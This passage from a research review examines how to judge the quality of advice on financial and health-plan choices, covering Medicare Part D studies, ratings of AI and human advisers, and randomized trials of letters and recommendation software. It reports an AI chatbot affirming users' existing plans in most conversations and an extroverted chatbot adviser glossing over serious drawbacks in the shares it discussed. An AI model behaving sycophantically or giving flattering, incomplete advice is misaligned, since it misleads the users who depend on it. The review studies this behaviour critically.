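Abaluck and Gruber (2016), in a reply also titled *Choice Inconsistencies among the Elderly*, objected that almost any choice can pass the test. A person can pass by choosing a plan that costs thousands of dollars more than another but has a very slightly higher quality rating. If there is no limit on how strongly people can prefer a brand, she can also pass by choosing any insurer, however expensive. This matters in practice because more than 5% of members in 2006 could have saved over $1,000 with a different plan.

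They are right that passing the test is weak evidence of a good choice, but failing it is strong evidence of a bad one, and many people failed. Plans from the same insurer should offer similar service, so preferring that insurer can't justify choosing the worse plan. Among people whose insurer offered a plan that was worse on both average cost and risk than another of its plans, 38% chose such a plan in 2006, compared with the 46% who would have done so by choosing at random. The share fell to 23% by 2010. Abaluck and Gruber warn against reading this as progress, because the amount people lost by not choosing the best plan grew over the same years.

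The two teams also disagreed about how strong the unmeasured tastes would have to be. A person might turn down one plan that is $10 cheaper and a little less risky than her own, and another that is $300 cheaper and equally risky. On the measure that Ketcham and colleagues used, an unseen advantage worth $10 is enough to explain her choice, and the median in the data was $47. Abaluck and Gruber point out that the advantage must be worth at least $300 to her, because she also turned down the second plan. The median on their measure was $166. Ketcham and colleagues replied that they had deliberately defined a narrower quantity. The higher figure is more relevant for grading an adviser, because the adviser could have recommended the cheapest plan.

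Abaluck and Gruber then checked several tastes that their estimate might have missed. They excluded people who bought drugs by mail, measured how many local pharmacies accepted each insurer's plans, and counted how many of each person's drugs needed the insurer's prior approval. None of these checks changed the estimated loss much, which makes those explanations unlikely but can't rule out ones that nobody measured.

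To show that the model left something out, Ketcham and colleagues added to it the letters and digits in the coded plan numbers that Medicare gives to researchers. Members had no reason to care about these characters, so the characters should have had no effect. Yet when Abaluck and Gruber repeated the exercise, people seemed willing to pay $31 for a plan with an extra "d" in its code and $71 to avoid one with an extra "x". The characters must reflect something else about the plans. Abaluck and Gruber accept that their model leaves things out, but argue that this doesn't distort their estimates for premiums and deductibles. In *Rejoinder to Abaluck and Gruber*, Ketcham, Kuminoff and Powers (2016) reply that this claim can't be tested.

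The two teams' estimates of the loss are closer than the tone of their exchange suggests. Using Medicare's complete records for 2006, Abaluck and Gruber estimate a loss of 19.6% of costs, or $272 a person, if every choice that their measures can't explain is a mistake, and 9.4%, or $134, if brand preferences and all the other unexplained choices reflect real tastes. Ketcham and colleagues get 28% to 31% on the first assumption and 7% to 14% on the second, depending on how they define a brand. The unexplained choices surely include both mistakes and real tastes, so the true loss probably lies between the estimates from the two assumptions.

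The complete records also corrected a graph in the 2011 article. The graph had shown that about 10% of people bought cover for the donut hole whether they spent a little on drugs or a lot, which suggested that they had ignored their own needs. The complete records showed that people who spent more were more likely to buy it, and Abaluck and Gruber conceded that the graph had overstated their case. Still, the cover would have saved money for 14.6% of members, and only 22% of those members bought it. The rest lost an average of $590.

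Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the cost calculators. In 2006 insurers often departed from their published terms, such as by paying for drugs that weren't on their lists. Ketcham and colleagues used the published lists, while Abaluck and Gruber used what insurers had actually paid where they could. The published lists are the fairer basis for judging a choice, since members couldn't have known what insurers would do later. Ketcham and colleagues also say that the other calculator treated every plan as if it covered every drug. In reality, the plans people turned down left out 15% of their drugs, compared with 7% for the plans they chose. An evaluator who makes that error can blame an adviser for avoiding a plan that wouldn't have covered the client's medicine.

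Ketcham and colleagues linked Medicare's records to a survey that tests members' knowledge of the drug programme, and identified members who seemed well informed and had avoided clearly worse plans. They then used these members' choices to estimate what similar but less informed members would want. This applies Bernheim and Rangel's idea, using a knowledge test instead of the analyst's opinion about which situations are confusing. The method assumes that informed and uninformed people have the same tastes once they are matched on things like age and health, which may not be true. People who don't read about drug plans may also be willing to pay more to avoid dealing with them.

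A later study, *Evaluating Consumers' Choices of Medicare Part D Plans*, tried to split the unexplained part of people's choices into tastes and mistakes. It estimated that mistakes caused a small loss on average but a larger one for people with dementia or depression. An adviser could therefore do little for the average member and still be valuable to those most likely to choose badly, which an evaluator who reported only the average would miss.

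### The cap on drug costs

All of these estimates come from years when there was no limit on what a member could pay for drugs. In 2006, members of the standard plan paid 5% of drug costs above $5,100, so someone who needed another $40,000 of drugs beyond that point owed another $2,000.

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 capped what Medicare members pay for covered drugs in a year, at $2,000 in 2025 and $2,100 in 2026. Premiums and spending on drugs that the plan doesn't cover don't count towards the cap.

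A cap makes risk less important when comparing plans. Suppose plan C capped the member's share of medical bills at $2,000. Its total cost in the worst year would fall from $4,300 to $3,300, and its expected cost from $2,170 to $1,970. Plan C would then be better than A for anyone with an r below about 0.0016, instead of 0.00019. The insurer would probably raise the premium to pay for the cap. If it added $200, the cap's average cost, C's expected cost would return to $2,170, but the threshold would still be about 0.00054. A would then suit a buyer better only if she would pay more than about $567 to avoid the $1,000 coin toss. The evaluator still needs some idea of her attitude to risk, but a rough one will more often be enough.

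The cap also makes some bad choices easier to spot. If two plans cover the same drugs and accept the same pharmacies, a member's drug bills under one can't exceed her bills under the other by more than the $2,100 cap. If one plan's premium is higher by more than that amount, it is dominated, whatever drugs she turns out to need.

The cap changes which plans are good choices for people with very expensive prescriptions. A woman whose cancer drug costs $10,000 a month will reach the cap under almost any plan that covers it. Among those plans, she is right to choose mainly by premium, which would have looked like a mistake in the 2006 data. An adviser would harm her most by recommending a cheap plan that doesn't cover her drug, because the cap wouldn't apply to the drug and she could owe its full price.

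## What user ratings and satisfaction can show

Judging a plan by its cost requires records of what people bought and an assumption about how they feel about risk. Asking users whether the advice was good requires neither, and their answers can cover things the records miss, such as whether the adviser was easy to understand. An evaluator could rely on these answers if users could recognise good advice. Researchers have tested whether users can do this by giving people advice of differing quality, and by changing how advice looks while keeping its substance the same.

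### Ratings of better and worse advice

Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, recruited 64 people at one university and analysed the answers of 60. Each participant played an investor described in a short story, such as a cautious person who wants a steady income. The story implied three preferences. A chatbot built on Llama-3.1 8B, a small language model, asked the participant about those preferences and then discussed four companies' shares, one at a time. The participant ranked the four by how much they wanted to invest in each, and rated the adviser from 1 to 7 on seven statements.

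A financial expert had already ranked the same shares by how many of the investor's preferences each one met. Takayanagi and colleagues measured choice quality by the correlation between the participant's ranking and the expert's, which is 1 when they match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. A participant who swapped only the top two shares would score 0.8.

In one half of the study, 29 people tried one adviser that had a summary of their stated preferences and one that did not. In the other half, 31 people tried two advisers that both had the summary, one instructed to be extroverted and the other conscientious.

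| Adviser | Match with the expert's ranking | Overall satisfaction | Willingness to use it | "Provides the financial knowledge needed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No summary | 0.11 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.5 |
| With summary | 0.31 | 5.7 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| Conscientious | 0.26 | 5.3 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Extroverted | 0.12 | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.7 |

The summary seems to have improved people's choices, but only the rating for financial knowledge rose by more than chance would easily explain. The summary also did harm when it was wrong. Participants scored 0.48 when the adviser had understood most of their preferences. When it had not, they scored −0.23, which means they tended to favour the shares that suited them least. The published averages imply that these participants still rated their satisfaction with the adviser at about 5.4 out of 7, compared with 5.8 for the rest.

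When people rated the two adviser personalities, they were more willing to use the extroverted one, although they made worse choices with it. It used more positive language and tended to overlook serious drawbacks in the shares.

This reversal is weaker evidence than it looks. The difference in willingness to use the advisers is statistically significant, but Takayanagi and colleagues report no test of the difference in choice quality. If everyone had ranked the four shares at random, the averages of two groups of 30 would often differ by about 0.15, which is roughly the gap between the two personalities. The study is also too small to show that users can't tell good advice from bad. Satisfaction rose slightly with the summary, and a larger sample might have confirmed the increase. Participants had no money at stake, and they judged advice meant for an invented person, from a model far weaker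 than today's chatbots.

Clients of human advisers have made the same kind of error with their own money. In 2011 the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), a financial regulator, studied retirement advice that 64 people had sought for themselves. At least two analysts graded each case as good, adequate or poor. According to *Disclosure* (2019), a joint report by ASIC and the Dutch regulator AFM, 86% of the clients thought their advice was good, while the analysts graded two cases (3%) as good and 25 as poor. Even if all 39 clients with good or adequate advice thought it was good, about 16 of the 25 with poor advice must have thought the same.

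ASIC said the benchmarks behind its grades covered such things as whether the adviser had looked into the client's circumstances and justified a change of product. The grades did not measure savings, so some of the poor advice may have done no harm. But the faults went beyond bad paperwork, since about 44% of the written advice did not consider how long the client's money would last in retirement.

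Ratings by many customers don't necessarily solve the problem. ASIC and AFM also describe a Dutch comparison of mortgage advisers, which found no relation between the advisers' online ratings and the ratings given to them by a bank they worked with. A bank may value different things from a borrower, so this is weaker evidence than the Australian study.

### The same recommendation in different words

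Ratings can also change when the recommendation stays the same. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) showed 285 American adults advice about everyday money decisions. They wrote three versions of each piece of advice, in the styles of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner and an online forum, with the same facts, figures, main reasoning and recommendation. Some participants saw a correct source label, some saw a wrong one and some saw none.

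The planner's style scored higher than the AI style on nine of ten ratings, by 0.20 to 0.47 standard deviations. The gap for overall quality was 0.27, so someone reading the planner's version would give a higher rating than someone reading the AI version about 58% of the time. Labels mattered less, and correct ones made little difference. But the AI-style advice scored 0.42 standard deviations higher on overall quality when a label credited it to a planner or a forum than when it was unlabeled.

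*Trustworthy FinAInce* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026) has the same number of participants, eight decisions, labelling scheme and exclusion rules as the earlier paper. It is almost certainly another analysis of the same experiment, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. Style, label and type of decision together explained no more than 15% of the variation in people's ratings of overall quality, trust and willingness to follow the advice. Adding people's other ratings of the same advice raised the figure for willingness to follow it to 83%, so a long questionnaire may measure little more than one general impression.

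Participants found the planner's style easier to read, which is a real advantage, so they weren't necessarily wrong to rate it higher. The experiment shows only that an adviser can raise its ratings without recommending anything better. Kapadia and colleagues never varied the recommendation, so their experiment can't show how much ratings would rise if the recommendation improved.

What people hear about an adviser before using it can also affect how they rate it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave 162 people one of six language models and told some of them that it was stronger or weaker than it was. The tasks were creating an image, writing a job application message and inventing funny acronyms. The description did not affect the quality of the work. However, people who were told that the model was stronger than it was began with a better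 opinion of it, and using it narrowed this gap but did not close it. Whether the model met expectations and how confident people felt working with it predicted how their opinions changed, but the quality of their work did not. If the same is true of financial advice, differences between competing advisers' ratings partly reflect how the companies advertise them.

### Trusted advice and unchanged decisions

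People can also rate an adviser very highly without acting any differently. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity, if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some had no discussion. The experimenters promised to carry out the winner's decision with real money.

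People rated the chatbot 0.98 standard deviations more rational and 0.92 standard deviations more trustworthy than the human advisers. The human advisers were other members of the public, so this doesn't mean people would prefer a chatbot to a professional. These advisers also made less effort, writing about 65 words per conversation compared with the chatbot's 525.

Donations averaged £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The study doesn't rule out a modest effect. When the chatbot was compared with no advice, the data were only about 2.4 times as likely if it had no effect as if it had one.

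The unchanged donations don't show that the advice was bad. No amount is the correct one to give, so someone who keeps £70 has not made an error for an adviser to fix. Good advice might have left her with the same plan and a better understanding of it. When they named a figure, the chatbot suggested donating £36.70 on average and the human advisers £35.90, so the two groups would have given about the same even if everybody had followed the suggestions exactly. An unchanged choice is much stronger evidence of bad advice when the choice is a dominated health plan, because someone who stays in plan B after talking to an adviser is still losing money.

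Maier and colleagues show that an adviser can get higher ratings for trust and quality without any detectable difference in what people decide. Some of the chatbot's appeal may have come from sycophancy, its tendency to support what the user already seemed to want. It affirmed the user's plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. When Maier and colleagues asked the model the donation question directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts, but with real users it suggested amounts much closer to what they had in mind. People who found their adviser, human or AI, more agreeable in this way also thought it less manipulative. This is only a correlation, and users in another experiment did not prefer a more sycophantic model.

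### People's own reports of gains and mistakes

Intuit Credit Karma, a personal finance company, surveyed 1,019 American adults in August 2025 about their use of generative AI. It also wrote the article reporting the results, *The rise of fin-AI*, which appeared in the Miami Herald. Of those who had acted on financial advice from AI, 80% said that AI had improved their finances. In the same group, 52% said they had made a poor decision or mistake because of the information it gave them, so at least 32% said both.

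That isn't a contradiction, since someone might save $600 a year with a chatbot's budget and lose $200 on a share it recommended. But the survey didn't measure the size of either effect, so it can't show whether people gained overall. It also can't separate the chatbot's contribution from other causes, such as a pay rise or a good year for shares. Eighty percent of those who acted on the advice said they had done their own research first, which might have led some of them to the same decision anyway.

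A more serious problem is that people compare their finances with what they had before, so they can overlook foregone savings, which depend on what they could have had. For example, a saver might move $10,000 from a bank account that pays no interest into the index fund with the 0.6% fee because a chatbot suggests it. If the fund grows, she can truthfully say that AI improved her finances, though she pays $50 a year more than she would in the matching fund with the 0.1% fee. She belongs to the 80%. Because she has never heard of the cheaper fund, she would not report a mistake, and the 52% includes only people who noticed one.

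The survey also provides little evidence about people who don't use AI for money advice or who ignored its suggestions. According to the Associated Press, Gallup's poll found that only about three in ten American adults had at least some confidence in AI's expertise for managing money, compared with about eight in ten for financial advisers. People who trust a chatbot enough to act on its advice may well be more inclined to credit it with good results.

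Fortune (2025) reported that two-thirds of people who had used AI for financial advice had followed it, but the sponsor's article puts the share at 85%. The article gives 66% as the share of AI users who had sought financial advice at all, so Fortune may have used the wrong figure.

### Why users cannot see their losses

The saver in the index fund never gets a bill for her $50, because the fund takes its fee out of her investment, at about $4 a month. If the index rises by 8% in a year, her $10,000 grows by about $740 instead of $790, which still looks like a good result. The extra cost of a bad health plan is easier to see in principle, because the buyer pays the premium herself. But to find the expected loss from plan B, about $34 a month, she would have to work out her bills under plan A.

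Luck makes it harder still. Suppose an adviser rightly moves a customer from plan B to plan A. With the odds from the first section, the customer has a 50% chance of no medical bills in any year, and in this example one year's bills don't affect the next. If she had no bills last year, she paid $2,300 under plan B. If she has $900 or $5,000 of bills this year, she pays $2,700 or $2,800 under plan A. A quarter of the people who get this advice will have no bills the first year and some the next, so their costs will go up after they follow it. An adviser who wrongly moves people from A to B would see the reverse. A quarter of them would pay less the next year and might well leave a good review.

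Many financial decisions also come up rarely, and their benefit or harm may appear only long afterwards, as ASIC and AFM point out. Someone who picks a pension at 30 may not know how it turned out until she is 65. Without a way to check the advice, people may judge the adviser by how well they get on. One investor told the Australian regulator that she had trusted a debenture salesperson after a good conversation in Polish. A debenture is a loan to a company, and this one had no credit rating.

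*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) shows how much feedback matters. Undergraduates answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot. On the first four, the chatbot always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. After each conversation, the experimenters told some of the students the correct answer. On the fifth question, the chatbot always argued against a correct answer that the student felt very sure of. The table shows how often it changed the student's mind.

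| | Chatbot right on the first four | Chatbot wrong on the first four |
|---|---|---|
| Students told the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students not told | 38% | 48% |

Students who learned the answers were far less likely to follow a chatbot that had misled them. Among students who did not learn the answers, the chatbot's record made no reliable difference to whether they followed it, and the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance.

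Ratings in two earlier experiments by the same team followed a similar pattern. When students learned the answers, they rated the accurate chatbot's reliability at 4.1 out of 7 and the inaccurate one's at 2.5. When they didn't, the ratings were 4.5 and 3.9, a difference that could be due to chance. The students were answering quiz questions with a chatbot instructed to persuade them, so these figures won't apply to someone choosing a pension. But a pension saver gets even less feedback than the students who were never told the answers, because those students at least finished all five questions in one sitting.

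### What ratings are good for

Ratings in these experiments partly reflected quality. In the study by Takayanagi and colleagues, people rated the better-informed adviser higher for providing the knowledge they needed. Even students who never learned the correct answers rated the inaccurate chatbot as making more errors than the accurate one (4.0 versus 3.0 on a seven-point scale). In a trial of help with choosing Medicare drug plans, satisfaction rose along with savings.

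People can judge an adviser best on things they already know. Jones and colleagues looked at the students' first conversations with the chatbot, which were about the questions the students felt most confident about. Before the chatbot had a track record, it persuaded them 84% of the time when its answer was correct and 57% of the time when it was wrong. Similarly, a woman choosing a health plan may not know whether its price is fair, but she can tell whether the adviser has her prescriptions and her doctor's name right. An evaluator would learn more by asking her about those details than by asking for a score out of five.

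Ratings are also the most direct way to find out whether advice was clear, how much effort it took to use and whether people trusted it. All three affect whether people follow the advice. If few people follow an adviser's good recommendations and its users say they couldn't understand the explanation, the company knows to fix the explanation. Trust is harder to interpret, because more trust in an adviser like Y from the first section would increase the harm. Whether people later switch plans is another sign of how they feel about their choice, although people in dominated plans often stay in them.

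Some people also value reassurance for its own sake. David Kendrick, a 53-year-old IT manager in Ohio who appears in WNYC's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?*, said that hearing from ChatGPT that his plans looked fine calmed his financial anxiety. That is a real benefit, but measuring foregone savings would not capture it. He had also asked whether to use extra income to pay off debt or add to his Roth IRA, an American retirement account, and followed the chatbot's advice to choose the Roth. Whether that was good advice depends heavily on his debt's interest rate, but he could feel equally reassured at 4% or 24%.

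## Trials of calculators, letters and recommendations

Researchers can test whether advice improves choices by giving it to some people at random and comparing their choices with those of people who didn't get it. Random assignment should make the two groups about equally healthy, well off and keen to save money. Before language-model chatbots became common, several teams ran such trials on simpler decision aids, such as letters, cost calculators and lists of recommended plans.

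### A letter that named the cheapest plan

Medicare members can compare drug plans for free with the Plan Finder, a calculator on Medicare's website that estimates what each plan would cost someone with a given list of prescriptions. Medicare's telephone staff will also run it for callers. But when Kling, Mullainathan and colleagues (2012) surveyed members across the country for *Comparison Friction*, only 18% had ever looked at a personalised comparison.

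The team then tested whether it would help to send people the comparison instead of waiting for them to look it up. In late 2006 they recruited patients of the University of Wisconsin's hospital system who were 65 or older and had a drug-only plan, and entered each person's prescriptions into the Plan Finder. The main analysis covers 406 people. A randomly chosen 209 received a letter with the predicted cost of their current plan for the coming year, the name and cost of the cheapest plan, the saving from switching and the deadline. A printout listed the costs of the other plans. The remaining 197 received a letter that only pointed them to the website.

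In the group that got personalised costs, 28% switched plans, compared with 17% of the others. Average predicted costs, including those of people who didn't switch, fell by $103 a year more in that group. The letter caused only about one recipient in ten to switch, so if it had no other effect, each extra switch saved about $1,000 a year. Switching took a phone call, and as Kling and colleagues argue, it is hard to believe that the trouble of making one cancelled out such a large saving.

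The average recipient could have saved $533 by moving to the cheapest plan, so the letter produced about a fifth of the possible savings. Only 9% of recipients moved to the plan it named, compared with 2% of the other group. Some of the recipients who switched to other plans may have used the printout to find one they liked better.

People may have ignored the free calculator because they didn't expect it to save them much. When the researchers asked members of the comparison group how much they could have saved with the cheapest plan, more than 70% of those who gave a figure guessed too low, and the average underestimate was over $400.

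The participants had volunteered for a study of drug plans, and they took more medicines and were better educated than most people their age. Education doesn't seem to explain the result, since the estimated saving was $129 for people without a college degree and $91 for graduates. The letter might also have led people to choose cheaper plans with worse service. Participants' later ratings of their plans showed no clear sign of this, but the sample was too small to rule out a slight decline.

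### People who shopped but did not switch

A much larger trial in Colorado had a less encouraging result. Americans without health insurance from an employer can buy it on marketplaces set up under the Affordable Care Act of 2010. Those who do nothing at the end of the year usually stay in their old plan, even if its price has gone up. In *Nudging leads consumers in Colorado to shop but not switch*, Ericson, Kingsdale and colleagues (2017) tried to get about 15,000 such households to shop around.

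*Improving Consumer Choices on Health Insurance Marketplaces in the United States*, a summary by the research network J-PAL, describes a trial with three groups. The first received only the marketplace's usual messages. The second also received two letters and two emails saying that switching might save money, and the third received the same extra messages with an estimate of how much the household could save on premiums. In the first group, 25% shopped on the marketplace's website. Both kinds of extra message raised this by about 6 percentage points, and the personal estimate made no further difference. Neither kind had a detectable effect on which plans people chose or what they paid in premiums, so counting only website visits would have made the messages look successful.

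J-PAL suggests that the Colorado messages failed because they told people how much they could save without naming a plan that would save it. Readers still had to search among more than 60 plans. This explanation is plausible, but the two trials differed in other ways. The Wisconsin participants had already agreed to join a study about choosing a plan, so they may have been more motivated. They were also choosing only drug cover, whereas the Colorado households were choosing insurance for all their medical care, and a cheaper plan might have meant finding new doctors.

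California's state marketplace used emails and letters to address a clearer mistake. Some low-income buyers choose a gold or platinum plan, the tiers with the most generous standard cover, although they qualify for a subsidised silver plan that would cost them less. The messages reduced such errors by 3.9 percentage points, according to Health Affairs. HealthPayerIntelligence reports that combining emails and letters worked better than email alone. The effect was modest, but the messages were cheap and few people would make this error knowingly.

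### Calculators in a simulated marketplace

The letters don't reveal how well people use a cost estimate once they have one. Johnson, Hassin and colleagues (2013), in *Can Consumers Make Affordable Care Affordable?*, studied this in six online experiments. They asked people to choose the most cost-effective plan for a family of three from a menu of four plans and another of eight. Participants knew how many doctor visits the family would make and what its other medical bills would be, so each menu had a correct answer:

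yearly cost = 12 × monthly premium + visits × charge per visit + min{other bills, deductible}

Suppose the family expects nine visits and $900 of other bills. A plan with a $300 monthly premium, a $20 charge per visit and a $1,000 deductible would cost $4,680. Another with a $350 premium, a $10 charge and a $500 deductible would cost $4,790, or $110 more.

All participants included in the analysis had passed a test on terms such as "premium" and "deductible". Even so, in the first experiment they found the cheapest of four plans only 42% of the time and the cheapest of eight 21% of the time. Paying them for correct answers didn't help. In the last experiment, people who stood to lose money for choosing expensive plans took 38% longer than those who didn't, but did no better.

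A calculator that displayed each plan's total yearly cost made no clear difference in one experiment. In another, it raised the share of correct choices by about ten percentage points, but only to 47%, even though seeing the totals should have made the task trivial. The average mistake was still $364. Johnson and colleagues estimated how much each part of the price influenced choices and found that people gave deductibles too much weight. The calculator reduced this bias but didn't remove it. Some people apparently saw the total, which already included the deductible, and then counted the deductible against the plan again.

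Calculators worked better when the experimenters first taught people how to work out a yearly cost, explained what the calculator did and checked that they understood. Preselecting the cheapest plan helped by a similar amount. People who had both aids did about as well as a group of MBA students who had no aid and chose correctly 73% of the time. Together, the two aids reduced the average mistake by $453, according to Columbia Business School.

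Participants rated their confidence at between 6.6 and 7.6 out of 9, but their ratings were almost unrelated to whether they had chosen correctly. Offering money made them more confident but no more accurate.

These experiments removed the hardest part of a real choice, guessing how ill the family will be. But real buyers have far more at stake than a dollar or two and can ask someone for help. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how people use a calculator than of how much money it would save them.

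### Adding a recommendation to the information

In *How Do Consumers Interact with Digital Expert Advice?*, Bundorf, Polyakova and Tai-Seale (2024) reported a trial that separated the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the facts behind it. *How do Humans Interact with Algorithms?* (2019), an earlier version of the paper, describes the trial in detail. The participants were patients of a large medical group in and around Palo Alto, California, choosing among 22 Medicare drug plans for 2017. The advice came from an earlier kind of prediction tool, not a chatbot.

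Bundorf and colleagues randomly divided 1,185 people into three groups:

- The control group saw a reminder of the deadline, along with links to Medicare's calculator and to free counsellors.
- The information group could use software that imported their prescriptions from their medical records. For each plan, it displayed the person's expected yearly cost and Medicare's quality rating, which runs from one to five stars.
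- The recommendation group could use the same software with two additions. It gave each plan a score out of 100, and labelled the three highest-scoring plans as recommended for that person.

The software calculated each plan's score from only its expected cost and star rating, both of which the information group could see. It also listed the plans in order of score for both groups, so the recommendation contained no new facts about the plans.

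The table shows results for the 928 people who answered a survey after the deadline, including some who never opened the software. Some respondents skipped individual questions.

| Outcome | Control group | Change with information | Change with information and recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched plans | 28% | +1 point | +8 points |
| Very satisfied with the process of choosing | 39% | +6 points | +8 points |
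| Expected yearly saving from changing plans | $112 | about $47 more | $94 more |
| Chose one of the three highest-scoring plans | 39% | +5 to 6 points | +5 to 6 points |

The changes in the information group were all small enough to be due to chance, but the recommendation group clearly switched more than the control group. Among the roughly 80% who logged in, the software with recommendations raised switching by 10 percentage points and cut expected costs by $116.

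In an interview with Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, *Machine-learning expert recommendations can influence Medicare Part D choice*, Bundorf said that customised information alone "didn't seem to be enough". That reading is reasonable, but the trial doesn't establish it. The difference in switching between the two software groups was only marginally significant, and the recommended plans gained about as many customers in the group that saw no recommendations. Those plans were at the top of both groups' lists, so their position may explain some of the gains.

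Another experiment supports the idea that recommendations help. In *Can Plan Recommendations Improve the Coverage Decisions of Vulnerable Populations*, people chose between hypothetical insurance plans and earned more if they chose well. A recommendation made them 21 percentage points more likely to pick the plan with the lowest expected cost. The improvement was clear when the recommendation came from a doctor or the government, but not when it came from the third source tested.

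Satisfaction was a poor guide to which version of the Palo Alto software saved people more money. It rose almost as much with information alone as with the recommendation, although the estimated saving from information alone was half as large. People offered recommendations were also 8 percentage points more likely to spend over an hour choosing, perhaps because they had something useful to look at.

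### Learning about plans and changing what people value

A recommendation can change someone's choice in two ways. She may learn something about the plans, such as what her drugs would cost under each. Bundorf and colleagues call this learning. She may also come to care more or less about a feature she already knew about, which they call interpretation. To separate the two, they used a model in which a person picks the plan with the highest value of

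value = −a × expected cost + b × star rating + c × brand + an unexplained part

Here a, b and c measure how much each feature matters to her, and b/a is how many dollars a year she would pay for one more star. If people already knew every plan's cost and rating, seeing them in the software would not change their choices. If they also knew how much they valued each feature, adding a score made from the same cost and rating would not change their choices further. Choices shifted at both steps, so Bundorf and colleagues concluded that people were unsure both about the plans' features and about how much they valued them.

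In the earlier version's estimates, people who saw only the information would pay $740 a year for an extra star, while those who also saw the recommendations would pay $483. In the published estimates, the recommendations reduced the value people placed on an extra star by 37% and on the most popular brand by 14%.

This makes the advice hard to grade. Suppose a woman is in a plan that has one more star than another and costs $600 more a year. A star is worth $740 to her, so she is $140 better off staying. The software recommends the cheaper plan, her value for a star drops to $483, and she switches. She has gained $117 by her new values but lost $140 by her old ones. An evaluator who looks only at expected cost would record a gain of $600.

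The methods described earlier for judging welfare mostly assume that advice changes what a person knows but not her tastes, so they can't settle cases where it changes both. She may have overrated star ratings because she didn't understand them, in which case the software corrected a mistake. Or she may have had good reasons to want a well-rated insurer, and the software led her to disregard them. A company paid to sell a particular plan could use the same kind of score to make people care about whatever that plan does well.

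Some of the apparent change in values may really be learning. Users had no obvious way to know that the score depended only on cost and stars, so they may have taken a recommendation as a sign that the plan was good in some other respect. People who saw the recommendations also used the software much more intensively, and may have learned more of the facts in it.

Any ranking of plans has to put some weight on each feature, so an adviser can't stay neutral about how much each one matters. Copying the weights from what similar customers chose isn't safe either, because it would also copy their mistakes, as Bundorf and colleagues point out. An adviser can still rule out dominated options, because no set of weights can justify choosing one.

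### Who seeks advice

The Palo Alto trial also shows how much a raw comparison of users with non-users can mislead. People who used the software with recommendations were 17 percentage points more likely to switch than people who used no software. Random assignment showed that the software caused only 10 of those points. The other 7 arose because the people who chose to log in were already more likely to switch.

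Members of the control group learned which group they were in only when they logged in and found no software. Those who logged in were still 21 percentage points more likely to switch than those who didn't. The reminder on the page may have prompted a few of them, but most had probably been planning to shop around anyway.

Getting people to try the software was the larger problem. The team invited 29,451 patients and offered each a $50 gift certificate, and about 4% joined. The trial's estimates imply that offering the recommendations to everyone who joined would have led to about 95 extra switches, or roughly one for every 300 people invited. The expected saving would be about $4 per invitation. These figures understate how many people would use such a tool in practice, because some of those invited couldn't take part without a drug-only plan, and joining a study takes more effort than opening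 a website.

Bundorf and colleagues used machine learning to predict how each of the 29,451 people would have responded to the software, based on ten characteristics such as age, income and number of prescriptions. Those predicted to respond most were the least likely to join the trial. The software would have raised the chance of switching by 3 to 4 percentage points more among people who stayed out than among those who joined. People who stayed out would also have saved about 10% more with the recommendations. The predicted effects were larger for older people, women, non-white patients and people who seldom used their online medical records.

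This finding is less secure than the main results. The predictions extrapolate from fewer than 1,000 volunteers to a much larger group, and the team couldn't rule out that the software affected everyone equally. When the team instead estimated how much each person could save by taking the top-scoring plan, it found that people with large potential savings were about as likely to join as everyone else. A company that tests an adviser only on people who seek it out can't assume that the result applies to everyone else.

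A letter avoids part of this problem because it reaches people even if they don't look for advice. But the recipient still has to act, and most recipients in Wisconsin, like the households in Colorado, did not switch.

### Why the trials measured predicted costs

The savings in Wisconsin and Palo Alto are differences in expected cost, not in what people later paid. In both trials, the researchers calculated what the drugs a person was using before the choice would cost under the old plan and the new one. Expected cost is a fairer test of a decision than later spending because it leaves out luck.

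The predicted saving is also far more precise than an estimate based on realised costs. Someone who stays in her plan has a predicted saving of exactly zero, and someone who switches has one that depends only on the two plans. In 2008, Kling and colleagues asked participants which drugs they had taken during 2007 and used the answers to estimate their actual costs. The letter group's costs were $137 lower than the comparison group's, but the margin of error ran from a saving of about $560 to a loss of about $290. For the same people, the predicted saving was $111, with a margin of error less than a quarter as wide. The team would have needed about 20 times as many people to measure the actual saving that precisely.

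Predicted costs have a serious weakness when the adviser and the evaluator use the same calculator. If the Plan Finder had the wrong price for a drug, the letter could have named the wrong plan, and the trial would still have counted a switch to it as a saving. Predictions also miss changes in health. The correlation between participants' predicted and actual costs was 0.68, and for one person in ten the actual cost was at least $1,872 higher than predicted. Kling and colleagues warn that insurers could also exploit a calculator that assumes people will take the same drugs next year. They could make their plans look cheap by cutting the prices of drugs that people take only briefly and raising the prices of those they take for years.

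Following people after they choose a plan can show effects that a cost prediction can't. In a later California trial, informational emails led a few more households to switch to better plans, but AIS Health's *Email ‘Nudges’ Spur Small Increase in Switching to Superior ACA Exchange Plans* (2024) reports that the emails had little effect on how much medical care people used.

An evaluator could use later records with less noise by calculating what the drugs people actually took would have cost under both the old and new plans. A new prescription would then add to the cost of both, and the difference between them would mostly reflect the choice of plan. Kling and colleagues instead compared the cost of the drugs people took in 2007 with what they had predicted for the old plan in 2006, so every new illness made the new plan look worse.

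## Defaults and smaller menus as the rival to advice

The trials of letters and calculators mostly compared them with little or no help. But an employer or a public insurance exchange can also get people out of a bad plan by changing the default, the plan a person gets by doing nothing, or by taking the bad plan off the menu. An adviser can do more good than no help and still do much less than either change.

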